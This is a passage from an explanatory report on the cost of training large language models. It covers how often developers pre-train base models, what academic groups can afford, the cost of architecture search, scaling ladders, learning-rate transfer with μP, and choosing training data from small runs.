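Two short runs also give the developer a model to sell after three months instead of six, and a fault that ruins one of them wastes half as much compute. A company with savings and an existing product can more easily risk a single large run than a company that would have nothing to sell if the run failed.

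*Managing frontier model training organizations*, which draws on private conversations with leaders at AI companies, recommends training fewer, more capable models on a set schedule. It also advises managers to expect failed runs and not to overreact to them. Hugging Face advises training a model every quarter, but that suits much smaller models, such as SmolLM3.

### When is the largest run a mistake?

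A larger run is a poor choice if spending the same money elsewhere would improve the final model more. OpenAI probably faced this situation after GPT-4.5. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

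In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 used $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Tripling the pre-training would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add $4 million. Epoch AI also estimates that with the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match the original model. These numbers are rough and exclude the experiments needed to develop the methods, but the difference is large enough to explain why OpenAI made GPT-5's final run smaller. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was still projected to grow, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

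The advantage could not last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months, and tripling it would then cost as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger runs.

The largest run can also be a mistake if the resulting model is too expensive to serve, as GPT-4.5 seems to have been. A developer may also need models of different sizes for different customers. DeepSeek had this reason to train V4-Flash as well as V4-Pro, because spending both budgets on one larger model would not have given it a cheap model.

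### How many new base models do developers make in a year?

A leading developer probably pre-trains two to four new base language models a year, often only one of them at its largest scale. Public information is too limited for an exact count. *Managing frontier model training organizations* mentions "those few annual runs" in pre-training and contrasts them with post-training, where a team can add improvements almost continuously.

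Counting releases gives a much higher number, because many releases share a base model. Epoch AI lists 12 OpenAI models from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. The table groups them by how Epoch AI estimated their training compute.

| Origin | Models |
|---|---|
| New language base model | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.5 |
| New video model | Sora Turbo |
| Reasoning model, presumably built on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini | o1-preview, o1, o1-mini, o3 (preview), o3-mini |
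| Update of GPT-4o | Image generation, computer-using agent, SearchGPT |

Only three of the 12 seem to have needed a new language base model, and only GPT-4.5 needed a run at the largest scale. Epoch AI had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from, and it assumed that training the reasoning model took at most 30% of the base model's compute.

OpenAI's chart of base-model losses gives a similar rate, with 13 models in the four years since GPT-3.5, or about three a year. The true number could be lower, because some of the 13 may share a base model, or higher, because the chart may leave out small models and failed runs. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would also show how many came from very large runs.

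The pace of full training runs may have increased in 2026. According to thezvi, the losses began to improve again with GPT-5.3, were much lower by GPT-6.2, and were lower still for an unreleased internal model. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.5 was a new base model, but some of the other improvements could have come from continued training of an existing base model.

DeepSeek seems to start new base models less often. It published the DeepSeek-V3 report in December 2024, built the reasoning model R1 on the same base, and introduced the V4 models in 2026 after two separate full runs.

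### What can an academic group afford?

An academic group can afford many experiments and perhaps a complete run of a small model. The table shows what $100,000 would buy at $2 per GPU-hour. The GPU-hours for the test by Hoffmann and colleagues and for Argonne's model are estimates that assume H100s at 35% utilisation.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Number that $100,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's standard ablation | 290 | 170 |
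| One model in Hoffmann and colleagues' direct test (10²¹ FLOP) | 800 | 62 |
| Argonne's two-billion-parameter model | 75,000 | 0.7 |
| SmolLM3 | 276,000 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | 2.7 million | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.5 | 185 million | 0.0003 |

The two-model test that favoured the Hoffmann scaling law over the Kaplan law would now cost about $3,200. A university group can therefore do important research on pre-training, even though it cannot train a competitive model.

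With $100,000, a group could also train a model with about 23 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, if it reached the same utilisation. This would be a complete pre-training run, but on only 460 billion tokens, about 4% as many as SmolLM3 was trained on. Academic clusters are likely to be slower, and the group would need part of its budget for preliminary tests.

Developers with access to a public supercomputer can do more, as Argonne's runs show. Nonprofit institutes can also have much larger budgets than a typical university group. Ai2 used between 100 and 600 GPUs at a time for four to five months to develop Tülu 3, according to Interconnects. That is about 290,000 to 2.2 million GPU-hours, or $0.6–4.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The upper end is close to the cost of pre-training DeepSeek-V3, but Ai2 used all of that compute for post-training, starting from base models that Meta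 had already pre-trained.

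## How does the cost limit the search for new architectures?

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the calculations inside them. Developers can look for better architectures by hand or automate the work, which researchers call neural architecture search. Both ways follow the same loop: propose a design, train a model with it, score the model, and use the scores to choose the next proposals. The cost is

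search cost = number of candidates × cost of training and scoring each one

It is too expensive to pre-train every candidate architecture at full size. Pre-training 100 candidates the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 266 million GPU-hours, more than all of Grok 4's training. Researchers therefore train small candidates, or predict how well candidates would score without training them.

### What recent searches cost

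*LLMForge* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) searches for small language models that run efficiently on phones and similar devices. It lets each layer have its own number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) and its own head sizes, which gives 11,250 possible attention designs per layer instead of the usual 27. With 40 layers there are about 10¹⁶² combinations, so any search can try only a tiny fraction of them.

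The program keeps a population of designs. In each round it combines pairs of good designs, deletes, copies or reorders layers, and changes some of the sizes. It then scores the results and keeps the best. On a combined measure of low loss and small size, this method reached 1.05, only slightly better than the 0.97 reached by proposing designs at random.

The team trained 2,053 random designs on 655 million tokens each to get scores for the program to learn from. Each model took 1.5 to 2 hours on one H100, so the whole set took about 3,100–4,100 GPU-hours, or $6,000–8,000 at $2 an hour.

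In *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for model designs suited to cars and robots. They evaluated 1,942 designs on a small NVIDIA computer but trained only 170 of them, on 10 billion tokens each. Each training run used eight H200 chips for about 10 hours. Together, the runs took 13,600 GPU-hours, about 1/200 of what DeepSeek-V3's training took.

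*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) compared far fewer designs at a much larger scale. It covered four architectures, each with and without one added component, at sizes from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. With several learning rates for each design, this came to 64 runs. A run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens took about 40,000 H200-hours and cost roughly $100,000. At the same rate per parameter and token, all 64 runs would have taken about 1.2 million H200-hours.

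| Study | Designs | Models trained | Tokens per model | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 2,053 | 2,053 | 655 million | 3,100–4,100 |
| Sun and colleagues | 170 | 170 | 10 billion | 13,600 |
| Allen-Zhu | 8 | 64 | 1–2 trillion | About 1.2 million |

Allen-Zhu used about 90 times as much computing as Sun and colleagues to compare one-twentieth as many designs. Part of the difference comes from tuning. The two studies that used less computing each used a single learning rate for all candidates, so a design that needed a different rate would have looked worse than it was.

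### Cheaper ways to score a design

Most methods for making architecture search cheaper reduce the cost of testing each candidate, and each method favours some designs over others. *ArchPilot* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the standard methods.

Early stopping ends the training of weak candidates before they finish. Suppose a program trains 64 candidates for 1/64 of the planned time, keeps the better half, doubles their training, and repeats this until one candidate has finished. The search then uses a sixteenth of the compute needed to train all 64 to the end. However, it discards half the designs after less than 2% of their planned training, so it favours designs that learn quickly at the start over those that would end up best. Early scores can also be misleading because the learning rate is still high, which was part of the problem with the Kaplan scaling law.

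Weight sharing trains one large network that contains all the candidate architectures as parts. To score a candidate, the program switches off the rest of the network and tests what remains, so one training run is enough to compare thousands of candidates. But the shared weights are a compromise, because the candidates would have learned different values if trained separately. A candidate can score well just because it suits the shared weights. The method also cannot test a design that does not fit inside the large network.

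A learned predictor estimates a model's loss from a description of its design. Jiang and colleagues fitted one to 1,642 of their trained models and tested it on the other 411. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Two simpler predictors scored 0.54 and 0.35. But to be sure of including the best 1% of the test designs, a researcher would have had to keep the predictor's top 97 on average, nearly a quarter of the set. Including the best 5% would have meant keeping the top 262, almost two-thirds.

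Sun and colleagues instead used a formula that predicts the loss from a model's depth, width and other dimensions. It explained about 95% of the variation in loss among models left out of the fit. Both predictors are reliable only for designs like those in the training set, so they are good for adjusting a transformer's proportions but poor for finding an architecture to replace it. Jiang and colleagues would need new training data for a different kind of attention, and they name the cost of such data as the main obstacle to searching among models with billions of parameters. Sun and colleagues warn that their formula may fail at other training budgets and would need reworking for architectures that replace standard attention.

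The scores that take the least compute need no training. A program passes a single batch of text or images through a network with random parameters and measures, for example, how sensitive the loss is to each weight. Yuan and colleagues note that the agreement between such scores and true accuracy varies across tasks and architectures. They cite a comparison of more than a dozen scores on 28 tasks, in which combining several improved the agreement by up to 42%. But measuring a network before training gives little information about what it will learn from trillions of tokens.

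Their own system trains each candidate for one pass over a tenth of the data, calculates several scores that need little compute, and adjusts the weight of each score after at least five candidates have been fully trained. They tested it on machine-learning competitions, where full training is practical. A leading language-model developer pre-trains only a few new base models a year, and these differ in much more than architecture, so the developer would have few comparable results for calibrating such scores.

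Another way to save compute is to keep training the same network when the candidate changes. Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, used this method to search for programs that generate synthetic training data. They trained a network for 15,000 steps on the first program's data, then for 5,000 more on each of nine rewritten programs. If a rewrite made the result worse, they went back to the previous checkpoint. The search took 60,000 pre-training steps, compared with 150,000 for ten separate networks.

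Continuing to train one network instead of starting fresh ones saved only 17–20% of the GPU time, because every candidate also needed fine-tuning, which took longer than the pre-training. The continued network ended with a lower perplexity than fresh networks did in an otherwise identical search, but over six paired runs the difference was just short of statistical significance. The continued network had received up to four times as much pre-training as each fresh network, which explains part of the difference.

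This method has a serious limit when applied to new architectures. The network had only 0.69 million parameters, and its shape never changed. A new architecture often can't use the old weights. When it can, the score favours designs similar to the one the weights were trained with.

### The dispute over the footprint of search

The best-known estimate of what an architecture search costs turned out to be far too high. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that the automated search that produced Google's Evolved Transformer, a translation model, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel. It estimated that the search would have cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million on rented chips.

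Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the search had emitted only 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the earlier estimate. The largest error was the assumption that Google had searched with much larger models, when it had used a small proxy task and scaled up only the winner. This alone made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high. The rest of the difference arose because Google's chips and data centres were more efficient than the averages that Strubell and colleagues had used.

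Three of the people who worked on the correction had also carried out the original search. They had an interest in a low figure, but the correction is more credible because they knew what Google had run, which outsiders could only infer from the published paper. Many readers had also mistaken the 284 tonnes for the footprint of training one model. The figure was for the search, which happens once and produces a result anyone can reuse.

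The dispute is now mostly of historical interest. Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 is nearly 50,000 times the corrected figure for the Evolved Transformer. Search became affordable because researchers stopped training candidates at full size, but the architectures that perform best at small size may not remain the best when scaled up.

### Do rankings hold at larger scale?

The best architecture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best one changed with size. The Evolved Transformer beat the ordinary transformer at the smallest sizes but lost its lead as the models grew. The ordinary transformer improved most consistently with scale, though it was not the best at every size.

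A small difference in how quickly two designs improve with compute can reverse their ranking. Suppose the ordinary design's reducible loss falls with training compute C as C^(−0.178), the rate in the refitted Chinchilla formula, and a new design's falls as C^(−0.170). If the new design starts with a 5% lower reducible loss at 10²¹ FLOP, the two designs have equal loss at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's compute. The new design is worse beyond that point. To predict this, a researcher would have to measure a difference of 0.008 between the exponents.

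A change of implementation, like a change of size, can undo a gain. Narang, Chung and colleagues, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), tested many published changes to the transformer with the same software and training set-up. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that did help were either minor or had been developed in that same software. Some of the published gains probably depended on details of the original implementation.

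More recent tests suggest that small experiments can also hide real differences between architectures. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), an earlier part of the same series as Allen-Zhu's study, compares architectures at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic research. Random variation between runs was so large that most differences between architectures were not statistically significant.

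Allen-Zhu repeated the comparison of transformers with and without Canon layers, using at least ten times as many tokens. Canon layers mix each token's values with those of the three tokens before it and make up less than 0.2% of the parameters. This time, the transformers with Canon layers did better in all eight matched comparisons. At 8 billion parameters, they reached the ordinary transformer's final score on MMLU, the set of exam questions, with about 28% fewer tokens. The text was also better than in the earlier experiments, so it is unclear how much the additional tokens helped reveal the difference.

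For transformers, the saving showed no sign of shrinking between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters. For gated linear attention, a design that keeps a running memory of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones, it shrank a lot:

| Parameters | Tokens saved by Canon layers, transformer | Tokens saved, gated linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 25% | 62% |
| 3 billion | 32% | 40% |
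| 8 billion | 28% | 24% |

A developer who had tested only the smallest size would have expected far too much from adding Canon layers to gated linear attention.

How two architectures rank can also depend on the rest of the design. Gated DeltaNet, which corrects what is in its memory instead of only adding to it, beat gated linear attention at every size. When both had Canon layers, their average scores were within 0.3 points of each other. Allen-Zhu concludes that Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate memory had mainly been doing the local mixing that Canon layers do more simply. If so, researchers who changed one component at a time could have credited the gain to the wrong one.

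The choice of test matters at least as much. With Canon layers, both of these designs scored higher than transformers on an average of 13 standard benchmarks, so a search that maximised this average would have chosen one of them despite a basic defect in recall. Allen-Zhu tested recall by asking the models for a birth year stated earlier in the input. With 500 tokens of unrelated text in between, the transformers answered correctly at least 99.5% of the time, and the models with fixed-size memories 72–98% of the time. With 2,000 tokens in between, the models with fixed-size memories reached 73% at best.

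Allen-Zhu proposes testing architectures on artificial tasks with models of fewer than 100 million parameters, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. These tasks had already shown that Canon layers help and that the two memory designs perform almost equally well. That is the best evidence here that cheap tests can pick out good architectures. But Canon layers came out of these same tasks, and the largest models in the study had only 8 billion parameters. Results on the tasks would have to predict how other people's designs perform in larger models before a developer could rely on them to choose an architecture for a full run.

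### Does the cost make developers conservative?

Developers have good reason to distrust new designs when a training run is expensive. Suppose a change would cut the cost of a run by 30% if it worked at full size, but waste the whole run if it failed. On average, the change saves money only if its chance of success is above 77%. If the developer could detect the failure after a tenth of the run, a chance above 25% would be enough. Making several changes at once adds to the risk, since five independent changes that each have a 90% chance of working have only a 59% chance of all working.

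DeepSeek-V4 is a useful case because DeepSeek published what it kept from DeepSeek-V3 and what it changed.

| Part of the model | Kept from V3 | Changed in V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall structure | Transformer | |
| Experts | Many small experts, plus a shared one; most of the method for spreading work among them | The function that scores experts; the first layers, which now use experts too |
| Prediction of further tokens during training | All of it | |
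| Attention | | Two kinds that compress earlier text, in alternating layers |
| Connections between layers | | Four parallel streams instead of one |
| Optimizer | AdamW for a few parts | Muon for most parameters |
| Tokenizer | Nearly all of it | A few special tokens |

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a single stream of values that runs through the whole network. An earlier method, hyper-connections, widens this into several streams and learns how to mix them. DeepSeek found that hyper-connections often made training unstable when many layers were stacked, which a test on a shallow network could easily miss. It solved this by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1 in every row and column, so that repeated mixing cannot amplify the values.

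*DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek kept many components it had already validated "to minimize risk", which made the architecture relatively complex. The company plans to reduce later models to the essential parts. It still added new parts, but caution discouraged it from removing old ones. This makes sense because showing that a component is no longer needed takes separate experiments, and the benefit may be only a simpler model.

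A developer can also let others take the risk. Moonshot AI had used a version of Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 before DeepSeek adopted the optimizer for V4. Other ideas have spread through open models in the same way. Allen-Zhu notes that some of the largest open hybrid models now combine ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet or Mamba2, another design with a fixed-size memory. Two open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have added short-range mixing similar to Canon layers.

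Developers do change their architectures, but cautiously. They replace parts of a design that already works and rarely start from a different one. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek but was more cautious, choosing a dense model for Llama 3.1 405B for the sake of stability. The cost of a run therefore can't be the only reason for developers' caution.

### Are better designs going untried?

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. On this view, transformers may dominate largely for this reason. Expensive runs would strengthen the effect. Engineers have spent years making transformers fast, while a new design starts with slow software. Researchers also have to judge the new design from a few small experiments.

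The software implementation can determine whether a new architecture looks worthwhile. For example, Canon layers slowed training steps by 12–14% in their first implementation, but by only 2–3% after Allen-Zhu merged them with neighbouring operations. A 10% gain would have outweighed only the smaller slowdown.

The opposing view is that the transformer has survived because it scales best. Tay and colleagues' results support this, as do the retrieval failures of models with fixed-size memories. The hybrids are further evidence, because their developers replaced most of the attention layers but still kept some.

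Researchers could help settle the matter by training each rival design at several sizes, with its own learning rates and well-optimised software, and comparing how fast the loss falls. Testing ten designs at 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of a full run's compute, with three learning rates each, would take about 43% of a full run. A large developer could afford that, but a university could not. It would also help to compare the designs both with equal amounts of arithmetic and with equal training time. If a rival does better for the same arithmetic but worse for the same time, it uses the hardware inefficiently, which better chips or software might fix.

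Cheaper computing provides another way to test whether high costs have kept researchers from finding better architectures. Colossus 2 could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training hundreds of times a month, so cost no longer prevents its owner from trying radically different designs at that size. If cost has been the obstacle, some better architectures should appear as such runs become routine. If none appear after many serious attempts, the transformer's success is probably due to its merits.

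Current evidence suggests that the transformer is better than alternatives that developers could introduce one part at a time, since good parts seem to reach large models fairly quickly. The evidence that it is better than designs that would replace the whole structure is much weaker. Few of those designs have had a well-tuned test at even 8 billion parameters, and companies that try one and fail have little reason to publish the result.

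## How far can small runs stand in for a full one?

Besides the architecture, a developer has to choose the training text, the learning rate, the batch size and dozens of smaller settings before a full run, and can't afford to try every option at full size. Small runs can predict a large model's loss well if the developer changes only the scale. They are less reliable for choosing between recipes that perform almost equally well, and they give little warning of instability in the full run.

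### Climbing a scaling ladder

A scaling ladder is a series of small runs that use the same recipe at increasing sizes. The recipe is everything except the scale: the architecture, the data and the rules for setting the learning rate and batch size. To choose between recipes, a developer

1. trains several small models with each recipe,
2. fits a curve to each recipe's final losses,
3. extends the curves to the compute of the planned run, and
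4. picks the recipe with the lowest predicted loss.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, recipes A and B both have an irreducible loss of 1.80. The rest of the loss falls with training compute C, as C^(−0.160) for A and C^(−0.165) for B.

| Training compute | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.845 | 2.890 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.523 | 2.546 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2.300 | 2.310 |
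| 10²⁵ FLOP (predicted) | 1.915 | 1.912 |

Recipe A does better in all three small tests, but B improves faster as runs get larger and should do better at full size. The predicted difference is only 0.003, but A would need about 18% more compute to close it.

Suppose the smallest model trained with B had reached a loss of 2.865 instead of 2.890, through luck in its random starting parameters. This error of less than 1% would lower B's fitted exponent from 0.165 to 0.160. B's predicted loss would rise to 1.917, so the developer would choose A.

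Such a small error matters because the three budgets span a factor of only 100, while the prediction is for a budget 10,000 times the largest. Repeating the six small runs with different random starts would help, and each repeat of the set would take only about 0.02% of the planned run's compute. Adding a test at 10²³ FLOP would take 1% of a full run's compute for each recipe. But the curves cross near that point, so the two losses would differ by less than 0.001, and the developer would still have to rely on the slopes.

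The developer also has to estimate the irreducible loss from the same few runs, which adds another source of error. The original fit to DeepMind's Chinchilla data and the later refit give estimates that differ by 0.13, which is more than the entire reducible loss of either recipe at 10²⁵ FLOP in the example. An error shared by both recipes affects their predicted losses more than their ranking.

The best-known successful prediction is of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, and it closely matched the final loss on a set of the company's own code. This was strong evidence that loss can be predictable over a very large range of compute. But OpenAI had already chosen the recipe, so the result doesn't show that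 developers can use a ladder of small runs to choose between two recipes that perform almost equally well.

Loss is still a standard basis for forecasts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls it "an excellent research tool" for this reason. He led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

### Carrying the learning rate from a small model to a large one

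A ladder is a fair test only if every model on it has suitable hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the developer chooses and training does not adjust. The best values usually change with model size.

The best learning rate depends on width, the number of values in each layer. Each value is a sum of contributions from all the values in the previous layer. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and a sum of n of them grows only with √n. A training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the resulting changes in the contributions add up, and their total grows with n.

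Adam, a widely used optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If a developer makes a layer 32 times as wide and keeps the same learning rate, each step changes the layer's output about 32 times as much. A rate that worked well in the small model then makes the large one overshoot.

Dividing the learning rate by 32 everywhere would create a different problem. The input layer looks up one set of values for each token and does not sum over the width, so its weights would learn too slowly. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, solved this with a separate rule for each type of layer. Their method is called maximal update parametrization, or μP. When the width grows by a factor of k, the rules for Adam are:

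| Weights | Learning rate | Variance of the random starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Divided by k | Divided by k |
| Output layer | Divided by k | Divided by k² |

The network must also divide its attention scores by the size of each head instead of by the square root of that size. With these rules, a training step has about the same effect on the network at any width, so a developer can tune a narrow model and copy the settings to a wide one.

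Yang and colleagues tested the idea on small image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. Under the usual rules, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten, and the narrowest network's best rate worked very badly on the widest. The best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192 when they used μP.

The largest test in "Tensor Programs V" used a model with 40 million parameters to choose training settings for one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as large. The large model beat the published results of OpenAI's GPT-3 model of the same size. The search used 7% as much compute as pre-training the large model once, while trying nine combinations of settings at full size would have used nine times as much. Because the comparison was with published results, other differences between the two training set-ups may explain some of the improvement.

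Later work has found several cases in which copying the learning rate is not enough:

- **Depth.** *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) increased the number of layers from 8 to 24, along with the width. The best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008. With an added correction for depth, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.016.
- **Length of training.** Longer runs need lower rates. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube-root rule, by which a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate.
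- **Weight decay.** This setting steadily shrinks the weights during training. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), μP helps mainly early in training unless the developer also adjusts the weight decay.
- **The optimizer.** *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that the best rate was unstable for two newer optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP, until the researchers added further corrections.

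Researchers also don't fully understand why μP works so well, since real training violates some of the assumptions behind it. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points to the input layer's learning rate as an explanation. This rate is much higher under μP than under the usual rules, and training becomes unstable if it is too low.

### Fitting a law to the best settings

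A developer can also measure how the best settings change with model size and extrapolate, instead of rescaling the network. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi did this for K2-Horizon, a family of six open models unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. In its small runs, the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters, so a model with four times as many needed about half the rate. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the team followed this rule from its 0.9-billion-parameter model up to its flagship, which has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active.

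Continued training needs a different law because the model has already learned a lot. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) first estimate how much compute a new model would need to reach the existing model's loss on the new text. They add the compute planned for the continued training and use the total to look up the best learning rate and batch size.

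To find the laws, they trained models with 100 million and 500 million active parameters, using nine combinations of learning rate and batch size for each. They applied the laws to a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Its starting loss corresponded to 7.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the planned training on 55 billion tokens added 2.1 × 10²¹. For the total of 2.8 × 10²¹, the laws gave a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch of 768 sequences. Both were outside the range the team had tried on the small models.

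| Settings for the 8-billion-parameter model | Average test score |
|---|---|
| As predicted | 51.3 |
| Learning rate 40% lower | 51.0 |
| Learning rate ten times as high | 47.6 |
| Batch a third as large | 51.0 |
| Batch about twice as large | 51.1 |

The main benefit of the prediction was avoiding a very bad learning rate. The other differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Results were similar for a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters.

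The search used 8.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Zhou and colleagues calculate that this saved 92.0% of the compute needed to try nine settings on the 8-billion-parameter model, and 73.1% for the mixture-of-experts model. Their figures for the compute used in a single run imply larger savings, about 96% and 86%.

But the alternative, a nine-run search, uses a lot of compute, and many developers would never consider it. For the mixture-of-experts model, the search on small models used 1.2 times as much compute as the continued training it was meant to improve. The method makes more sense if a developer reuses the laws for several models or for a much larger one. Zhou and colleagues did not test it above 8 billion parameters, and they warn that models with 70 billion or more may need new constants.

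### Getting many results from one run

To fit a scaling law, a developer needs the final losses from training on many different amounts of text. If the learning rate falls throughout training, each amount needs a separate run, because a longer run stopped early has a higher loss than a run planned to end at that point. Using losses from partway through longer runs was one of the errors behind the Kaplan scaling law.

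The solution is to hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. Until the rate starts to fall, a run planned for 20 billion tokens is identical to one planned for 100 billion. The developer can therefore train one model at a constant rate, save checkpoints along the way, and finish each checkpoint with a short period of training in which the rate falls.

Suppose a developer wants results at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 billion tokens, and the learning rate decays over the last tenth of each run. Five separate runs would use 300 billion tokens. With a shared run, the part at a constant learning rate uses 90 billion and the five decays use 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 billion, for a total of 120 billion. The results are slightly worse than those from five fully tuned runs, because the best learning rate depends on the length of training.

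The schedule is useful for full runs too, because the developer does not have to fix the number of tokens in advance. Five of the six K2-Horizon models kept their peak learning rate until the end of the main phase of pre-training. The team then averaged the last four to six checkpoints, which has much the same effect as lowering the rate, and lowered the rate itself during mid-training.

A constant learning rate may keep training unstable for longer. In the K2-Horizon model whose learning rate fell throughout, 91% of the loss spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with 43–67% in the runs with a constant rate. The team suspects that the constant rate caused the difference, but the runs also differed in size and data.

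### Choosing the training data

The choice of data is harder to test than the learning rate, because some kinds of text help a small model quickly but give a large one little further benefit. The K2-Horizon team compared three mixtures: one with more web text, one with more mathematics and one with more examples of instructions and answers.

For each mixture, the team trained 33 models with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their losses on several kinds of text. It fitted a scaling law to the losses on each kind and extrapolated to models with 3.6, 7.0 and 31.2 billion parameters, each trained on 20 trillion tokens. It then converted the predicted losses into scores on 13 benchmarks, using a separate formula it had fitted to earlier experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

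| Mixture | Share of web text | Share of instruction data | Measured score, 1.5 billion parameters | Predicted score, 31.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.8% | 4.1% | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| Instruction-heavy | 23.0% | 13.1% | 40.5 | 55.1 |

The instruction-heavy mixture was best at every checkpoint of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, and the web-heavy mixture was worst at the end. The predictions reversed this order at all three target sizes, and the team based its final data on the web-heavy mixture.

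Even if all 99 small models on the ladder had been as large as the largest, they would have used only about 1.2% of the compute for pre-training K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model. But their results had to be extrapolated a very long way, to a 31.2-billion-parameter target that needed about 7,000 times as much compute as the largest run on the ladder. The target also had 640 training tokens per parameter, while the small models had 10 to 60. Sardana and colleagues found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra text, so the predicted scores may be too high. It is unknown whether the error would change the ranking.

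The final models all come from the winning mixture, so their good results don't show that the instruction-heavy one would have been worse. A smaller model could have tested this directly, since the predicted gap was 2.2 points at 3.6 billion parameters, nearly the same as at 31.2 billion. At 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, one more run at the smaller size would have cost about $0.8 million, compared with almost $7 million at the larger.

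Small runs can also give the wrong answer because of their training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used models with 125 million parameters to compare DCLM, an open web dataset, with a version from which they had removed more repeated text. DCLM did better at one common learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better at a slightly higher one.

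When researchers use small models to compare datasets, they usually train every model with the same settings so that the comparison is fair. Wang and colleagues argue that they should instead compare the best result each dataset gives after tuning, because the team that trains the full-size model will tune the settings for whichever dataset it receives.

Their explanation for the reversals starts from a single training step. The change in loss on the test text is approximately

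−aη + bη²

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training text points the model in the right direction, and b measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose a is 1.0 and b is 0.5 for one dataset, and they are 0.9 and 0.3 for another, in arbitrary units. At η = 0.1, the first dataset lowers the loss by 0.095 and the second by 0.087. At η = 1, the second is better, with a reduction of 0.6 against 0.5.

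Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual for the small models, typically between 0.00001 and 0.000001. At that rate, the b term hardly matters. The small models learn much less, but the developer only uses them to rank the datasets and then discards them.

To test this, the researchers trained small models, with 70 to 125 million parameters, on each of 23 datasets. They compared the resulting dataset rankings with those from larger models, of up to a billion parameters, tuned separately for each dataset. The experiments took more than 20,000 training runs. When the small models used ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. With the low rates, it was above 0.92 for all three types of small model. Choosing a dataset from small runs at ordinary rates could leave the large model's loss more than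 0.25 above the best available.

This is good evidence for the remedy at these sizes, but a billion parameters is still small. Most of the tests used 20 tokens per parameter, and none repeated any text. At a very low learning rate, the ranking of datasets also depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles the test text. The method may therefore miss effects like the one K2-Horizon's team predicted, in which a type of data helps at first and then stops helping. A developer could use low learning rates to discard poor datasets and a ladder to compare the best ones.

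### What small runs miss

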